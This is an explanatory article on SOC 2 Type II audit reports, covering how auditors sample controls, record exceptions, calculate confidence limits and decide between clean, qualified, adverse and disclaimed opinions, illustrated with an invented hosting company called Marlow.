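# Exceptions in SOC 2 Type II reports: how they are reported, how readers act on them, and what follows for AI developers' safety frameworks

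## What a SOC 2 Type II report contains

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is an examination in which an independent accounting firm reports on how a company protects the systems and data its customers rely on. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards. The companies examined sell outsourced services such as cloud hosting, payroll processing, and online software. The standards call such a company a service organization and its customers user entities, but in ordinary business language they are the vendor and the customer. A customer that hands its payroll to a vendor still answers to its own staff and regulators for what happens to the data, but it can rarely inspect the vendor's systems itself, so it reads the SOC 2 report instead.

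The examination covers the vendor's controls, which are procedures or technical measures, such as closing a departing employee's accounts, that the vendor says it operates to reduce risks. For a Type II report, the accounting firm (the auditor) tests the controls over a period, often twelve months, and reports the results, including any instances where a control did not operate as described. Auditors call each such instance a deviation, but most people call it an exception once it is in the report.

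### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

Before SOC 2, vendors used reports under Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), a 1992 AICPA standard for reporting on outsourced work that might affect a customer's financial statements. Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* traces the spread of these reports to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after which US public companies needed evidence about their suppliers' controls. Customers then began to ask for SAS 70 reports as evidence of security, which the standard was not designed to provide, and vendors advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified".

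SAS 70 was not suited to proving that a vendor was secure. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* explains that it applied to controls over financial reporting and came with no standard set of controls. Each vendor's management chose which controls the auditor would examine, and could unintentionally leave out a critical one. The research firm Gartner (2010) complained that many vendors, and often their customers and accountants, were misusing SAS 70 as proof of security.

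The AICPA launched SOC 2 in 2011, and a separate report, SOC 1, covers financial reporting. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor judges controls against the AICPA's published criteria, and the vendor's management must sign a written statement about the controls. Zeltser, a security executive, points out that the vendor still defines the boundary of the system and picks the auditor.

### Who commissions it, who signs it and who may read it

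The vendor hires the auditor. By then, according to KPMG's white paper *SOC2* (2025), the vendor's management should have decided which services the report will cover, which categories of criteria apply, what period to examine and how to treat subcontractors. Management also chooses between two types of report.

A Type I report (the AICPA writes "type 1" and "type 2") covers a single date. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the vendor has described its system properly and whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type II report covers a period. The auditor gives the same opinions for that period, adds one on whether the controls operated effectively, and describes the tests and their results. A Type I report has no test results, so it lists no operating exceptions, even if the controls work badly in practice.

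No rule fixes the length of the period a report covers. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), Chris Halterman, who chaired the AICPA's task force on the subject, wrote that there was no generally accepted minimum, but that the period had to be long enough for the auditor to form an opinion and for readers to get what they needed. The travel company ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers the three months from December 2024 to February 2025, while the software company OneTrust's report (2025) covers the full year to the end of September 2025. The difference matters when counting exceptions, because a quarterly control would operate about once in ATPI's period and four times in OneTrust's. KPMG gives 30 to 45 days after the end of the period as the usual target for issuing the report, so a customer who reads a twelve-month report on the day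 it is issued is reading about events between one month and about thirteen months old.

Only a certified public accountant, or a firm of them, can sign a SOC 2 report. Dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations, but most are not accounting firms and so cannot give the opinion, as the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* notes. Many refer their clients to accountants who can.

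The signed report is not meant for the public because people who don't know enough about the vendor, its services and its system are likely to misunderstand it (AICPA, 2022). The vendor and the auditor therefore agree on the intended readers, and the auditor ordinarily adds a notice that restricts use to them. Intended readers can include customers, business partners and their accountants, and regulators who understand the subject. They can also include prospective customers, so the report is used in sales negotiations. The notice does not prevent the report from being published. For example, OneTrust has posted its report on its own website, although the report limits its use to "specified users".

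### The parts, and what the auditor stands behind

Most reports have four parts, and some have a fifth. The order varies. ATPI's report begins with management's assertion, while a reader's guide from SANS, a security training organization, lists the auditor's opinion first.

| Part | Who writes it | What the auditor answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Auditor | All of it: this is the signed opinion |
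| Management's assertion | Vendor | Its own opinion on the same matters, not the vendor's wording |
| System description | Vendor | Whether it meets the AICPA's criteria for descriptions |
| Criteria, controls, tests and results | AICPA (criteria), vendor (controls), auditor (tests and results) | The tests and results, and the opinion on the controls |
| Other information (optional) | Vendor | Nothing |

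The opinion covers only the presentation of the description, the design of the controls and their operation, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a table on the US Labor Department's website. The auditor assesses design and operation by asking whether the controls gave "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee, that the vendor met its service commitments and system requirements. Service commitments are the promises a vendor makes to customers in contracts and published policies. System requirements are the specifications the system must meet to keep those promises and obey the law.

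The auditor judges the controls only against the vendor's principal commitments, meaning those relevant to customers in general. If one customer has negotiated more uptime than the others, the AICPA's guidance is that the vendor would ordinarily leave that promise out of the description. The auditor then does not judge the controls against it, and the customer has to ask the vendor about it separately.

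Management's assertion is a short statement by the vendor's managers that the description is accurate, that they designed the controls suitably and, for a Type II report, that the controls operated effectively. It adds no evidence, but it commits the vendor to these claims before the auditor gives an opinion on them.

The system description is usually the longest part of the report. The SANS guide recommends it to readers who have time for only one part, because it shows whether the auditor examined the service they are buying. The vendor writes the description under AICPA rules, which prohibit describing a control that nobody is performing. They also prohibit advertising "puffery", since an auditor cannot evaluate it objectively. In a Type II report, the description must include significant changes to the system during the period the report covers.

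The description also has to disclose the nature, timing and effect of security incidents that resulted from controls that were badly designed or not operating, or that otherwise caused a significant failure to meet the vendor's commitments. The AICPA gives the example of a breach that happened six months before the period began and was still not fully fixed, which the vendor would probably have to disclose. The vendor may keep its account of an incident general enough that it does not help an attacker. A reader looking for control failures can check the description for incidents and the test results for exceptions.

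In most reports, the section on the auditor's tests is a long table that lists each control with the criterion it serves, the auditor's test and the result. Exceptions appear in this table. The vendor may add a final section, which it often uses to respond to the exceptions. The auditor's opinion does not cover that section, so readers have only the vendor's word for what it says.

### Criteria from the AICPA, controls from the vendor

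The AICPA's trust services criteria specify outcomes, and the vendor decides how to achieve them. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether processing is complete, accurate and timely), confidentiality and privacy. Common criteria apply to all five categories. Security requires only these, while each of the other categories adds its own. The vendor chooses which categories the report covers. ATPI's report covers security and availability, and OneTrust's covers those two and confidentiality.

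CC6.2, one of the common criteria, requires in part that "user system credentials are removed when user access is no longer authorized". It sets no deadline and names no method, so different controls could satisfy it. One vendor might write, "The IT team disables a departing employee's accounts within one business day of the employee's last day." Another might allow five days, and a third might have its personnel software close the accounts automatically.

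The auditor tests the control that the vendor wrote, so closing an account on the third day is a deviation if the vendor promised to close it within one day, but not if it promised five. A vendor can therefore have more exceptions than a competitor because it set itself a stricter rule. The auditor's opinion on design limits how lax a vendor's rules can be, since a control that left accounts open for months could hardly achieve the outcome in CC6.2 even if staff followed it perfectly.

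Below each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", which are characteristics to consider when designing or evaluating a control. Neither the vendor nor the auditor has to address every one. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but did not change the criteria (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). A vendor can omit a criterion only if it is not relevant to the system, and must explain why in its description of the system. For example, a company policy against sharing personal data does not exempt the vendor from the privacy criteria on disclosure to third parties.

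Zeltser thinks the vendor still has too much freedom. He argues that it has an incentive to draw the boundary around its strongest processes and to time the period so that it misses a bad stretch. He infers this from the incentives and cites no count of cases. The AICPA's rules partly address the problem, because a description may not omit or distort information that is likely to matter to readers' decisions, and the vendor has to clarify the boundary wherever readers might mistake it. But an accurate description of a narrow system meets those rules, so a customer has to compare the boundary with the service it uses.

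### Subcontractors and customer-side controls

A vendor that rents its servers from a cloud provider depends on the provider's controls as well as its own. If the vendor chooses the inclusive method, the description includes the provider's relevant controls and the auditor examines them. If it chooses the carve-out method, the examination excludes them, and the vendor lists only the types of control it assumes the provider operates. The description must then make clear that the vendor can meet the related commitments only if those assumed controls work.

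With a carve-out, an exception at a subcontractor, such as the cloud provider, will not appear in the vendor's test results. The vendor must still operate its own controls for monitoring the subcontractor, such as reading the subcontractor's Type II report, and the auditor can test whether it did so. A customer who wants details of the subcontractor's exceptions also needs the subcontractor's report. Under the 2018 guidance, the vendor is only asked to consider naming the subcontractor, so the customer may first have to find out who it is.

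Some controls belong to the customer. The AICPA uses the term complementary user entity controls for those the vendor assumed customers would operate when it designed its system, and without which its own controls are not enough. The SANS guide gives the example of a customer who dismisses an employee and has to tell the software vendor to remove that person's access. The AICPA uses the term more narrowly. In its discussion of CC6.2, a vendor meets the criterion if it acts on the customer's list of authorized users, even if the list includes people who should not be on it. The AICPA treats supplying a correct list as the customer's responsibility, not as a complementary control. Under either reading, if the customer never reports the dismissal, the account stays open and the auditor has no exception to record.

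### No pass mark, and a public version without the tests

A SOC 2 examination produces an auditor's opinion, either clean or modified, rather than a pass or fail, a score or a certificate. A clean opinion can accompany a table with exceptions in it. Tool vendors nonetheless promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, although the Journal of Accountancy remarks that SOC 2 examinations never use the term. Even the SANS guide refers to whether a company "passed". A vendor that advertises itself as "SOC 2 compliant" has told customers, at most, that an auditor issued a report. Customers still need to know the report's type, period, categories, boundary and opinion, and then to look at the exceptions. According to Halterman, Type II reports include the tests so that readers can work out how the results affect their own company.

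A vendor that wants something to publish can commission a SOC 3 report, which anyone may read. It uses the same trust services criteria and contains an auditor's opinion on whether the controls operated effectively, but it describes the system only briefly and leaves out the tests and their results. Halterman warned at the launch that in many cases it would not give readers enough detail. For example, a member of the public cannot tell from a SOC 3 report whether a vendor with a clean opinion had no exceptions or a dozen.

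## How an auditor finds and records an exception

An exception is a departure from a rule that the vendor wrote for itself. Marlow, an invented company that hosts personnel records for other businesses, has this control in its report: "The IT team disables a leaver's accounts within 24 hours of the end of employment." Marlow's Type II report covers January 1 to December 31, and 600 people left the company in that time. The auditor sampled 25 of them and found that the IT team had disabled two people's accounts late, one person's after three days and the other's after eleven.

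The auditor reaches that result in several steps, and a different choice at any of them could have changed the number of exceptions in the report.

### Listing everyone who left

The auditor usually begins by walking through the process with the people who run it. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide, the manual for these examinations, suggests asking during the walkthrough about times when a control did not operate and how the process varies between types of event (extracts in Unified Compliance, *Determine if the audit assertion's in scope controls are reasonable*). At Marlow, the auditor might learn that contractors' departures are handled differently from employees'.

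The auditor then needs the population, meaning every time the control should have operated. For a weekly control, the population is the weeks in the period. A control on leavers operates only when somebody leaves, so Marlow has to produce a list of leavers, and the auditor has to check that it is complete.

Moschella, in *SOC 2 Challenges*, uses this control to show how a list can mislead. A vendor could take its list of leavers from the payroll system or from the ticketing system managers use to tell the IT team that someone has left. Tickets are the worse source because a leaver whose manager never raised a ticket is missing from the list, and that person's account is the one most likely to still be open. A sample drawn from tickets therefore makes a pass more likely.

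Moschella, a senior manager at an accounting firm, adds that the auditor has to record how the vendor extracted the list. The vendor can supply a screenshot of the search settings or a copy of the query, or the auditor can watch someone run it. If Marlow's search stopped at October 31, the list would lack two months of leavers, and nothing in the spreadsheet would show the gap.

### Choosing the sample

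The audit firm Linford & Co lists four ways to choose a sample. In random sampling, a number generator picks the names. In systematic sampling, the auditor takes names at a fixed interval, such as every 24th name to get 25 from 600. In haphazard sampling, the auditor picks names without a tool while trying to avoid bias. In block sampling, the auditor takes a run of adjacent names. Auditors may use any of these methods, but only random sampling properly supports the statistics below.

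Firms also differ on how many items to test. Linford & Co start with a sample of 25 when the population is 250 or more and they expect no deviations. *Understanding Your SOC 1 Report*, from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, gives a usual rule of 10% of the population, with a minimum of three and a maximum of 30. Under that rule, the auditor would test 30 leavers at Marlow.

Samples are much smaller for controls that operate rarely. For a monthly control, Linford & Co would test three months of the year and treat any deviation as a failure of the control. Even so, if a vendor skipped the control in two months out of twelve, a random sample of three months would miss both about 55% of the time.

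### Deciding that a deviation is real

For each of the 25 leavers, Marlow's auditor compares the employment end time in the personnel system with the time the access log shows the account was disabled. This gives stronger evidence than asking the IT manager whether the team meets its deadline. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* ranks inspecting records, or re-performing a sample of transactions, above observation and inquiry.

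A late date in the log is at first only a suspected exception. The auditor asks the vendor for anything that might explain it, which I.S. Partners, another audit firm, describes as a request for logs, policies and evidence of other controls. If Marlow shows that one person's leaving date was a typing error, there was no deviation. But if the IT team closed an account within the hour and kept no record of it, the auditor has no evidence that the control operated and may still record an exception.

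Once the vendor has no further explanation for an exception, the auditor can test more items to see whether the problem is widespread. In Linford & Co's example, if one of 25 employees has missed security training, the auditor extends the sample to 40. If the auditor finds a second, the sample grows to 60, and if there is a third, the auditor stops and concludes that the control is not operating effectively.

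These steps allow for some failures. Finding no failures in 25 items, one in 40 or two in 60 would each leave the auditor about 90% confident that the true failure rate is below 10%. The actual assurance is slightly weaker because the auditor gets more than one attempt, so a control with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would still pass about one time in eight.

Schellman's *Management of Exceptions and How to Manage Them* (2016), which concerns SOC 1 reports, explains that if the auditor extends the sample and finds no further exceptions, the auditor may judge that the control operated effectively but still reports the original exception. The exception also stays in the report if the vendor later fixes the problem, though the auditor can test the fix and report that as well.

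Under Linford & Co's approach, two deviations would presumably take Marlow's sample to 60. Marlow's auditor stopped at 25 and recorded the two failures.

### Failures of design and failures of operation

Marlow's two late removals are failures of operation. The AICPA uses this term when a properly designed control does not operate as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to perform it effectively. A failure of design occurs when the controls would not reduce a risk enough even if everyone followed them.

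Suppose Marlow's control covered employees but no control covered contractors. The IT team could meet its deadline for all 600 leavers while contractors kept their access for months after leaving. Sampling would find nothing wrong, because the control worked as designed. To find the problem, the auditor has to compare the control with the risk and notice that contractors are not covered.

Late removal of access can result from a flaw in a control's design or a failure in its operation. EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting* lists common reasons for late removal, including personnel departments that do not tell the IT team about departures and inaccurate end dates for contractors. If Marlow's procedure requires the personnel team to send a notice and somebody forgets, the control failed in operation, but if the procedure doesn't assign anyone to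 send one, the design is at fault.

Reports contain many more operating failures than design failures. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024), which analyzes more than 400 reports issued by the firm's UK practice between 2021 and 2023, attributes 83% of exceptions to operation and 17% to design or implementation. The sample covers several standards besides SOC 2. It also includes Type I reports, which contain no tests of operation, so the operating share in Type II reports alone is probably higher.

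I.S. Partners also counts misstatements in the system description as exceptions. For example, Marlow's description might say that the company reviews all accounts every month when nobody does. The auditor may then ask management to delete the control from the description, according to Unified Compliance's extracts from the 2018 guide. If management agrees, the reader never learns that Marlow once claimed to do the review. The auditor still has to decide whether the remaining controls meet the criteria, so deleting a control doesn't help a vendor that needed it to meet them.

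### What the entry should contain

A good entry for Marlow might read: "For 2 of 25 leavers selected, the IT team disabled accounts 3 days and 11 days after employment ended, rather than within 24 hours." It gives the sample size, the number of failures and what went wrong. "Exceptions noted in the removal of access" would also be accurate, but a reader could not tell whether the auditor had found two late removals or twenty, or whether the accounts were still open.

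The three items come from a rule older than SOC 2. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of public-company auditors, includes it in *AI 18*, an auditing interpretation that elaborates on the same standard as SAS 70. The auditor must say whether the items tested were a sample or the whole population. If there are exceptions that could be relevant to readers, the auditor must also give the sample size and the number and nature of the exceptions. The report should also include any causes or correction status the auditor has identified.

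The auditor must report exceptions even after concluding that the vendor achieved the control objective, so a report can carry a clean opinion and still list exceptions. But the auditor judges which exceptions "could be relevant", and the standard phrase for a clean result is "No relevant exceptions noted". The interpretation covers reports on controls over financial reporting, so it shows where the convention came from but does not govern SOC 2. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide has its own section on describing tests and results, according to the contents list on the bookseller World of Books' site.

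The description of the test matters as much as the result. KPMG warns that some auditors describe their procedures in generic language, which may mean the testing was shallow or not tailored to the vendor. For example, if Marlow's auditor wrote "Inspected evidence of access removal," a reader could not tell whether the auditor had compared two timestamps or looked at a policy document.

### What two failures in 25 can tell a reader

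Two failures in 25 is a failure rate of 8%, which would mean 48 late removals among the 600 leavers. But another random sample could easily have contained no late removals, or four, so a reader also needs to know how high the true rate could plausibly be.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no more than two failures in 25 is the sum of the chances of finding none, one and two:

(1 − *p*)²⁵ + 25*p*(1 − *p*)²⁴ + 300*p*²(1 − *p*)²³

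The sum falls as *p* rises. It reaches 5% when *p* is about 23.1%, where the three terms are roughly 0.1%, 1.1% and 3.8%. That value of *p* is the one-sided 95% upper limit. If more than 23.1% of leavers had kept their access too long, a sample would contain two or fewer failures less than one time in twenty. For Marlow, 23.1% is about 139 people. The same method gives a lower limit of 1.4%, or about nine people.

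| Result of the test | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Upper limit as leavers out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 late out of 25 | 0% | 11% | 68 |
| 2 late out of 25 | 8% | 23% | 139 |
| 2 late out of 60 | 3.3% | 10% | 61 |

The last row shows what Marlow could have reported if its auditor had extended the sample to 60 and found no more failures. The same two late removals would then have looked much less serious, so a vendor has good reason to ask for the extra testing. The risk is that the extra 35 leavers might include more failures.

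As the top row shows, a sample can contain no failures even when the control sometimes fails. If the true failure rate were 5%, about 30 people at Marlow would have kept their access too long, but a sample of 25 would contain no failures 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ = 0.277). A sample of 60 would contain none only about 5% of the time. So a vendor with one exception may be no worse than a competitor with none, whose auditor happened to draw different names.

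These figures assume random selection from a complete list and independent draws. The draws are not quite independent when the auditor picks 25 different people out of 600, but the error is small. The sample also doesn't show whether the late removals caused harm. Each one left an account open for some days, and finding out whether anyone used it would take a separate check.

### The figures a reader may not get

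A reader can work out the failure rate and its upper limit from the sample size and the number of failures. To convert them into a number of people, the reader also needs the population size, which *AI 18* specifically excuses the auditor from giving. PCAOB's archived *Service Organizations* dates this rule to April 1995. A customer who reads "2 of 25" has to ask for the population of 600 unless Marlow or its auditor volunteers it.

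Readers learn less when the auditor finds nothing, because the interpretation requires the sample size only when there are exceptions to report. "No relevant exceptions noted" could follow a test of 25 leavers or of five. The upper limit is 11% if none of 25 was late, but 45% if none of five was. The required items also don't include how the sample was selected, so a reader may not know whether the calculation is justified.

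### Controls that did not operate or that changed

Some controls are never triggered during the period. For example, a vendor may promise to notify customers within three days of a data breach and then have no breach. The auditor has nothing to sample and can neither confirm that the control works nor record an exception, so readers should not count the control as having passed.

According to Schellman, the 2022 edition of the AICPA's guide added advice on how auditors should assess controls that did not operate during the period, or that last operated before it began, how to present them in the report, and how to explain any effect on the opinion. For instance, an annual test of the backup systems might fall in November, just before a report like ATPI's that covers December to February. Unified Compliance's extracts show that in such cases the auditor considers whether the control runs often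 enough to give reasonable assurance, and whether changes to the system since the last run have made it less effective.

A control can also change partway through the audit period. If Marlow had relaxed its deadline from 24 hours to 72 hours on July 1, an account that the IT team closed after two days would be a deviation in June but not in August. An opinion on the whole year has to cover both versions, so the auditor would need to divide the leavers by date and test each group against the deadline that applied at the time. If 300 people had left in each half, a single sample of 25 would include only about a dozen from each, which would be weak evidence about either deadline. A reader comparing this year's exceptions with last year's should first check whether the wording of the control has changed, since a fall might only reflect a looser control.

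### Incidents that the vendor must disclose

Exceptions come only from the items that the auditor tested, and at Marlow the auditor did not test 575 of the leavers. An intruder could have used one of their accounts. The vendor must disclose certain security incidents in its system description whether or not they involve sampled items, which partly fills this gap.

The duty applies to periods ending after December 15, 2018 (Plante Moran, *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports*, 2019). Before then, according to Linford & Co, a report would mention an incident only if it resulted from a control failure, not merely because it made the vendor miss its commitments.

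The AICPA gives vendors questions for deciding which incidents to disclose. Besides control failures and missed commitments, the questions cover whether a law requires public disclosure, whether the incident affects the vendor's finances enough to appear in its financial statements, whether it led to legal or regulatory sanctions, and whether it caused the vendor to cancel major contracts. Linford & Co thinks a vendor that answers yes to any of these should probably disclose the incident.

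One of their examples is the ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. By their account, the attackers got in through a former employee's account that the company had not removed and that had no multi-factor authentication. If something similar happened at Marlow, the vendor would have to describe it even if the leaver was not among the 25.

If management discloses an incident of this kind, the auditor is likely to conclude that it resulted from controls that were badly designed or not operating effectively, according to Unified Compliance's extracts from the AICPA's guide. A customer who finds an incident in the description but no related exception in the test results should ask the vendor which control failed. The explanation may be harmless, such as a sample that did not include the account involved. The rule's weakness is that management makes the first decision about which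 incidents qualify, and it can't disclose an incident that nobody detected.

### Which controls fail most often

Logical access controls, which limit who can get into systems, produce the most exceptions in SOC 2 reports. EY surveyed more than 2,000 SOC reports that supported customers' financial audits for 2024 and 2025, and found that these controls accounted for 40% of the deviations in SOC 2 reports and 52% in SOC 1 reports. Marlow's late removals are therefore a typical finding.

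EY's figure is a share of all deviations, not a failure rate. Several of the AICPA's common criteria concern access, so a SOC 2 auditor tests many access controls. Those controls would produce many of the exceptions even if they failed no more often than others. The sample consists of reports that financial auditors needed, so it may not represent vendors whose services have little to do with their customers' accounting.

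KPMG report each category's share of both controls and exceptions, although their categories are narrower. In their UK reports, system access made up 8% of controls but 17% of exceptions. Management reviews, in which a manager checks someone else's work, made up 40% of controls and 30% of exceptions. Authorization controls made up 15% of each. On these figures, access controls do seem to fail unusually often, although KPMG's data cover several kinds of report and mostly financial companies.

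KPMG attribute the findings on access mainly to missed deadlines and missing evidence, and recommend automating the removal of accounts. Automation makes sense for a control like Marlow's, where a person has to remember to act within a day. Their broader claim that manual controls are more likely to fail has less support. Manual controls accounted for 89% of the operating exceptions, but also for 85% to 88% of all controls in the period, so they failed only slightly more often than average.

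## When exceptions change the auditor's opinion

Most exceptions do not change the opinion at the front of the report. Hauser, who works in IT audit at the accounting firm GBQ, writes that the opinion will usually stay the same when one or two leavers in a sample of 25 kept their access too long. Marlow had two such leavers in a sample of 25. Whether its opinion should also stay the same depends on whether other controls kept those two people out of the personnel records that Marlow hosts.

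### One opinion, three conclusions

The auditor gives conclusions on the system description, the design of the controls and their operation in paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) of the opinion. Any one of these conclusions can be unfavorable while the other two are favorable.

Welsh's *Can You "Fail" a SOC 2 Examination?* (2022) gives an example for paragraph (a), a payroll company whose system description leaves out how it takes in and processes payroll. Keiter's *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2 reports* gives one for paragraph (b). A vendor's staff regularly review who has access to a system, but the query that produces their list leaves out outside suppliers. The staff could do every review on time and still never see the suppliers' accounts. Hauser's example, also for paragraph (b), is a rule that gives the IT team 30 days to remove a leaver's access, which she considers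 too slow even if the team always meets the deadline. Marlow's late removals are relevant to paragraph (c).

Because of the wording of paragraph (c), a report can contain both a clean opinion and a list of exceptions. Managers use the same wording in their own assertion. In the Type II report published by the software company minware (2025), managers state that the controls "operated effectively throughout the period" to provide reasonable assurance that minware achieved its service commitments and system requirements, provided that its subcontractors and customers also operated the controls assumed of them. They do not claim that each control worked every time.

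### Four opinions

An unqualified, or clean, opinion means the auditor has no reservations about any of the three conclusions. Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers are called modified opinions. The auditor chooses among these by judging whether a problem is material and whether it is pervasive.

Under the AICPA's current definition, quoted in the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, misstatements and omissions are material if there is a substantial likelihood that, individually or together, they would influence the judgment of a reasonable user. The definition refers to users of financial statements, but the AICPA adopted it for examinations such as SOC 2 as well as for financial audits. A SOC 2 auditor would ask whether a reasonable customer would judge the vendor differently if the opinion mentioned the problem.

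*AU-C 705 Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, on Safari Books Online, gives the AICPA's definition of pervasive for financial audits. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond specific parts of the financial statements, or if they are confined to parts that make up a substantial proportion of the statements. SOC 2 auditors apply the same idea to the criteria.

The auditor also has to distinguish evidence of a failure from a lack of evidence. The following choices depend on that distinction and on the size of the problem.

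| | Material, but confined to part of the system | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a failure | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

If Marlow had lost its access logs for one application, the auditor might have qualified the opinion for that application alone. If it had lost the logs for every system, the auditor would probably have had to disclaim, which means giving no opinion. Welsh adds that a disclaimer can follow when managers agree to sign the assertion, then refuse, and the law does not let the auditor withdraw. She cites a rule from the SOC 1 standard that an auditor who disclaims should not list the procedures performed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. A customer could therefore learn less about individual exceptions from a disclaimer than from an adverse opinion.

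Auditors differ somewhat on where to draw the line between qualified and adverse opinions. According to Schellman's *What Determines a Qualified Opinion in a SOC Report?*, a vendor that achieved some of its commitments gets a qualified opinion, and a vendor that missed most or all of them gets an adverse one. This is close to counting missed commitments. The AICPA's definition of pervasive is broader, since a failure in one area can be pervasive if the area is a large enough part of the whole. For a company like Marlow, whose main service is keeping personnel records private, an auditor could argue that a complete breakdown of access control is pervasive even if every other criterion is met.

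A qualification is also narrower than a customer may think. Linford & Co's *SOC Qualified Opinions & What they Mean for Your Organization* explains that it relates to areas the report covers, not to whether the vendor can stay in business.

### From a failed test to a failed criterion

Welsh lists the factors that auditors weigh when deciding whether exceptions like the late removals should change their opinion. They include the tolerable rate of deviations, how pervasive the deviations are, how likely they are to cause errors in customers' data, how large those errors could be, and whether an unmodified opinion would mislead readers. Part of her list refers to errors in customers' financial statements, which suits a SOC 1 report better. For Marlow, the equivalent harm is a former employee reading or altering personnel records.

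The tolerable rate is the highest failure rate an auditor will accept before concluding that a control did not operate effectively. Suppose Marlow's auditor would accept 10%, the level implied by Linford & Co's sampling plan. The sample of 25 had two failures, an observed rate of 8%, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 23%. On a strict reading, the auditor therefore cannot conclude that the control worked. Hauser's rule of thumb makes sense only if auditors accept a rate above 10%, or if they usually find other controls that did the same job.

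A criterion often has other controls besides the one that failed. The *2024 SOC Benchmark Report* from CBIZ, a US accounting and consulting firm, found an average of 107 security controls per SOC 2 report reviewed. The security category has 33 criteria, so each has about three controls on average, and more if some controls serve several criteria. The auditor has to work out which criteria depended on the failed control and which other controls still support them.

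Welsh gives an example in which software developers can put their own changes into the live system and no later check would find an improper change in time. Those facts are enough for the auditor to modify the opinion, even without evidence that any developer misused the access.

Schellman gives the example of a dismissed employee who kept privileged access to an insurance claims system, and suggests three controls that might keep the auditor's opinion unqualified. The vendor might have removed the employee's access to a separate network that staff must go through to reach the claims system, caught the account in a regular access review, or monitored activity closely enough to find out whether anyone used the account after the dismissal. The network barrier prevents misuse of the account, while the review only shortens the time in which it could happen, and monitoring reveals it afterward.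 An auditor who relied on monitoring would also need to know that the vendor looked at the logs.

The auditor then considers the exceptions together. Two controls that back each other up can each fail without much harm, as long as they do not fail at the same time. Exceptions spread across unrelated criteria may leave every criterion met, while a smaller number under one criterion may leave it with no working control.

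### Case A: the opinion stays clean

Suppose that Marlow's staff reach every application through single sign-on, which uses one login for all of them. The accounts that the IT team disabled 3 days and 11 days late were in the application that holds customers' personnel records. But the team had disabled both people's single sign-on accounts on the day each person left, so neither could reach the application.

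The auditor cannot take Marlow's word for this and has to confirm from the access logs that the team disabled the single sign-on accounts on time. The auditor would want to check all 25 leavers, because evidence about two people is a weak basis for judging the 575 whom nobody tested. They also have to confirm that the personnel application accepts no other login. If it also accepted a separate password, a leaver could still have signed in after the team closed the single sign-on account.

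If the checks pass, Marlow meets CC6.2. That criterion requires it to remove credentials when access is no longer authorized, and the credentials that gave access to the records were removed on time. Single sign-on is the compensating control, meaning one that limits the harm when another fails. The auditor reports "2 of 25" in the table and gives a clean opinion. If the table also lists the single sign-on control in its own row, with its test, a careful customer can work out why the opinion is clean.

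### Case B: the auditor qualifies the opinion

Now suppose Marlow has no single sign-on. Staff log in to the personnel application with a password from any browser, and no other control blocked the two leavers during the 3 and 11 days their accounts stayed open.

Under a second control for the same criterion, Marlow's managers are supposed to review the list of account holders every quarter and remove anyone who should not be on it. This review would rarely catch an account open for 11 days, but it would catch one the IT team had forgotten altogether. The auditor examined all four quarters and found that managers had missed two reviews.

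Either exception might have been tolerable alone. If managers had held all four reviews, a forgotten account could have stayed open for about three months at most. If the IT team had met its deadline every time, managers would have found few leavers' accounts still open. With both controls unreliable, a forgotten account could stay open much longer. For example, if managers had missed the June and September reviews, the account of someone who left on April 1 could have stayed open until the end of December.

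The auditor concludes that Marlow did not meet CC6.2. The failure is material, since a company choosing someone to host its personnel records would want to know that former employees could still log in. It is also confined, because the controls for Marlow's other criteria, including those over software changes and backups, worked. The auditor therefore issues a qualified opinion.

A qualified report has an extra paragraph, headed "Basis for Qualified Opinion", in which the auditor explains the problem. Keiter's *Types of Audit Opinions in SOC 2 Reports* describes the opinion that follows as an "except for" statement. For Marlow, the two paragraphs might read:

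> Marlow states that its IT team disables a leaver's accounts within 24 hours and that managers review all accounts every quarter. For 2 of the 25 leavers we sampled, the IT team disabled accounts 3 and 11 days after employment ended. Managers missed two of the four quarterly reviews. As a result, the controls did not provide reasonable assurance that Marlow removed user credentials when access was no longer authorized (criterion CC6.2). In our opinion, except for the matter described above, the controls operated effectively, in all material respects, throughout the period January 1 to December 31 to provide reasonable assurance that Marlow achieved its service commitments and system requirements.

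The second paragraph is easy to mistake for good news when skimming, because most of it is the same as in a clean opinion. The words "except for" introduce the finding, a convention that comes from financial auditing. *AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the regulator of public-company audits, defines a qualified opinion as one stating that the accounts are fair "except for the effects of the matter(s) to which the qualification relates".

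Paragraphs (a) and (b) of Marlow's opinion remain unqualified because the system description was accurate, since the reviews existed, and the controls would have worked if people had performed them. If managers had held none of the four reviews, the auditor would also have had to question paragraph (a), because a vendor may not describe a control that nobody performs.

An auditor has a little less freedom in wording a modified opinion than a clean one. Under the general US standard for such examinations, an auditor may give an opinion either on the controls or on management's assertion about them. According to CPA Academy, a qualified or adverse opinion should address the controls, even if management admits the problem in its assertion. Otherwise, the auditor could truthfully call that assertion fair despite the failure.

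Marlow's wording is invented because published SOC 2 reports with qualified opinions are hard to find. Vendors sometimes publish reports that list exceptions, as the hosting company Springs Hosting (2025) has done. But a vendor largely controls who sees its report, and a vendor that received a qualified opinion has little reason to publish it. Few people besides auditors and the customers who receive the reports know how real qualifications are worded.

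### How often exceptions lead to a qualification

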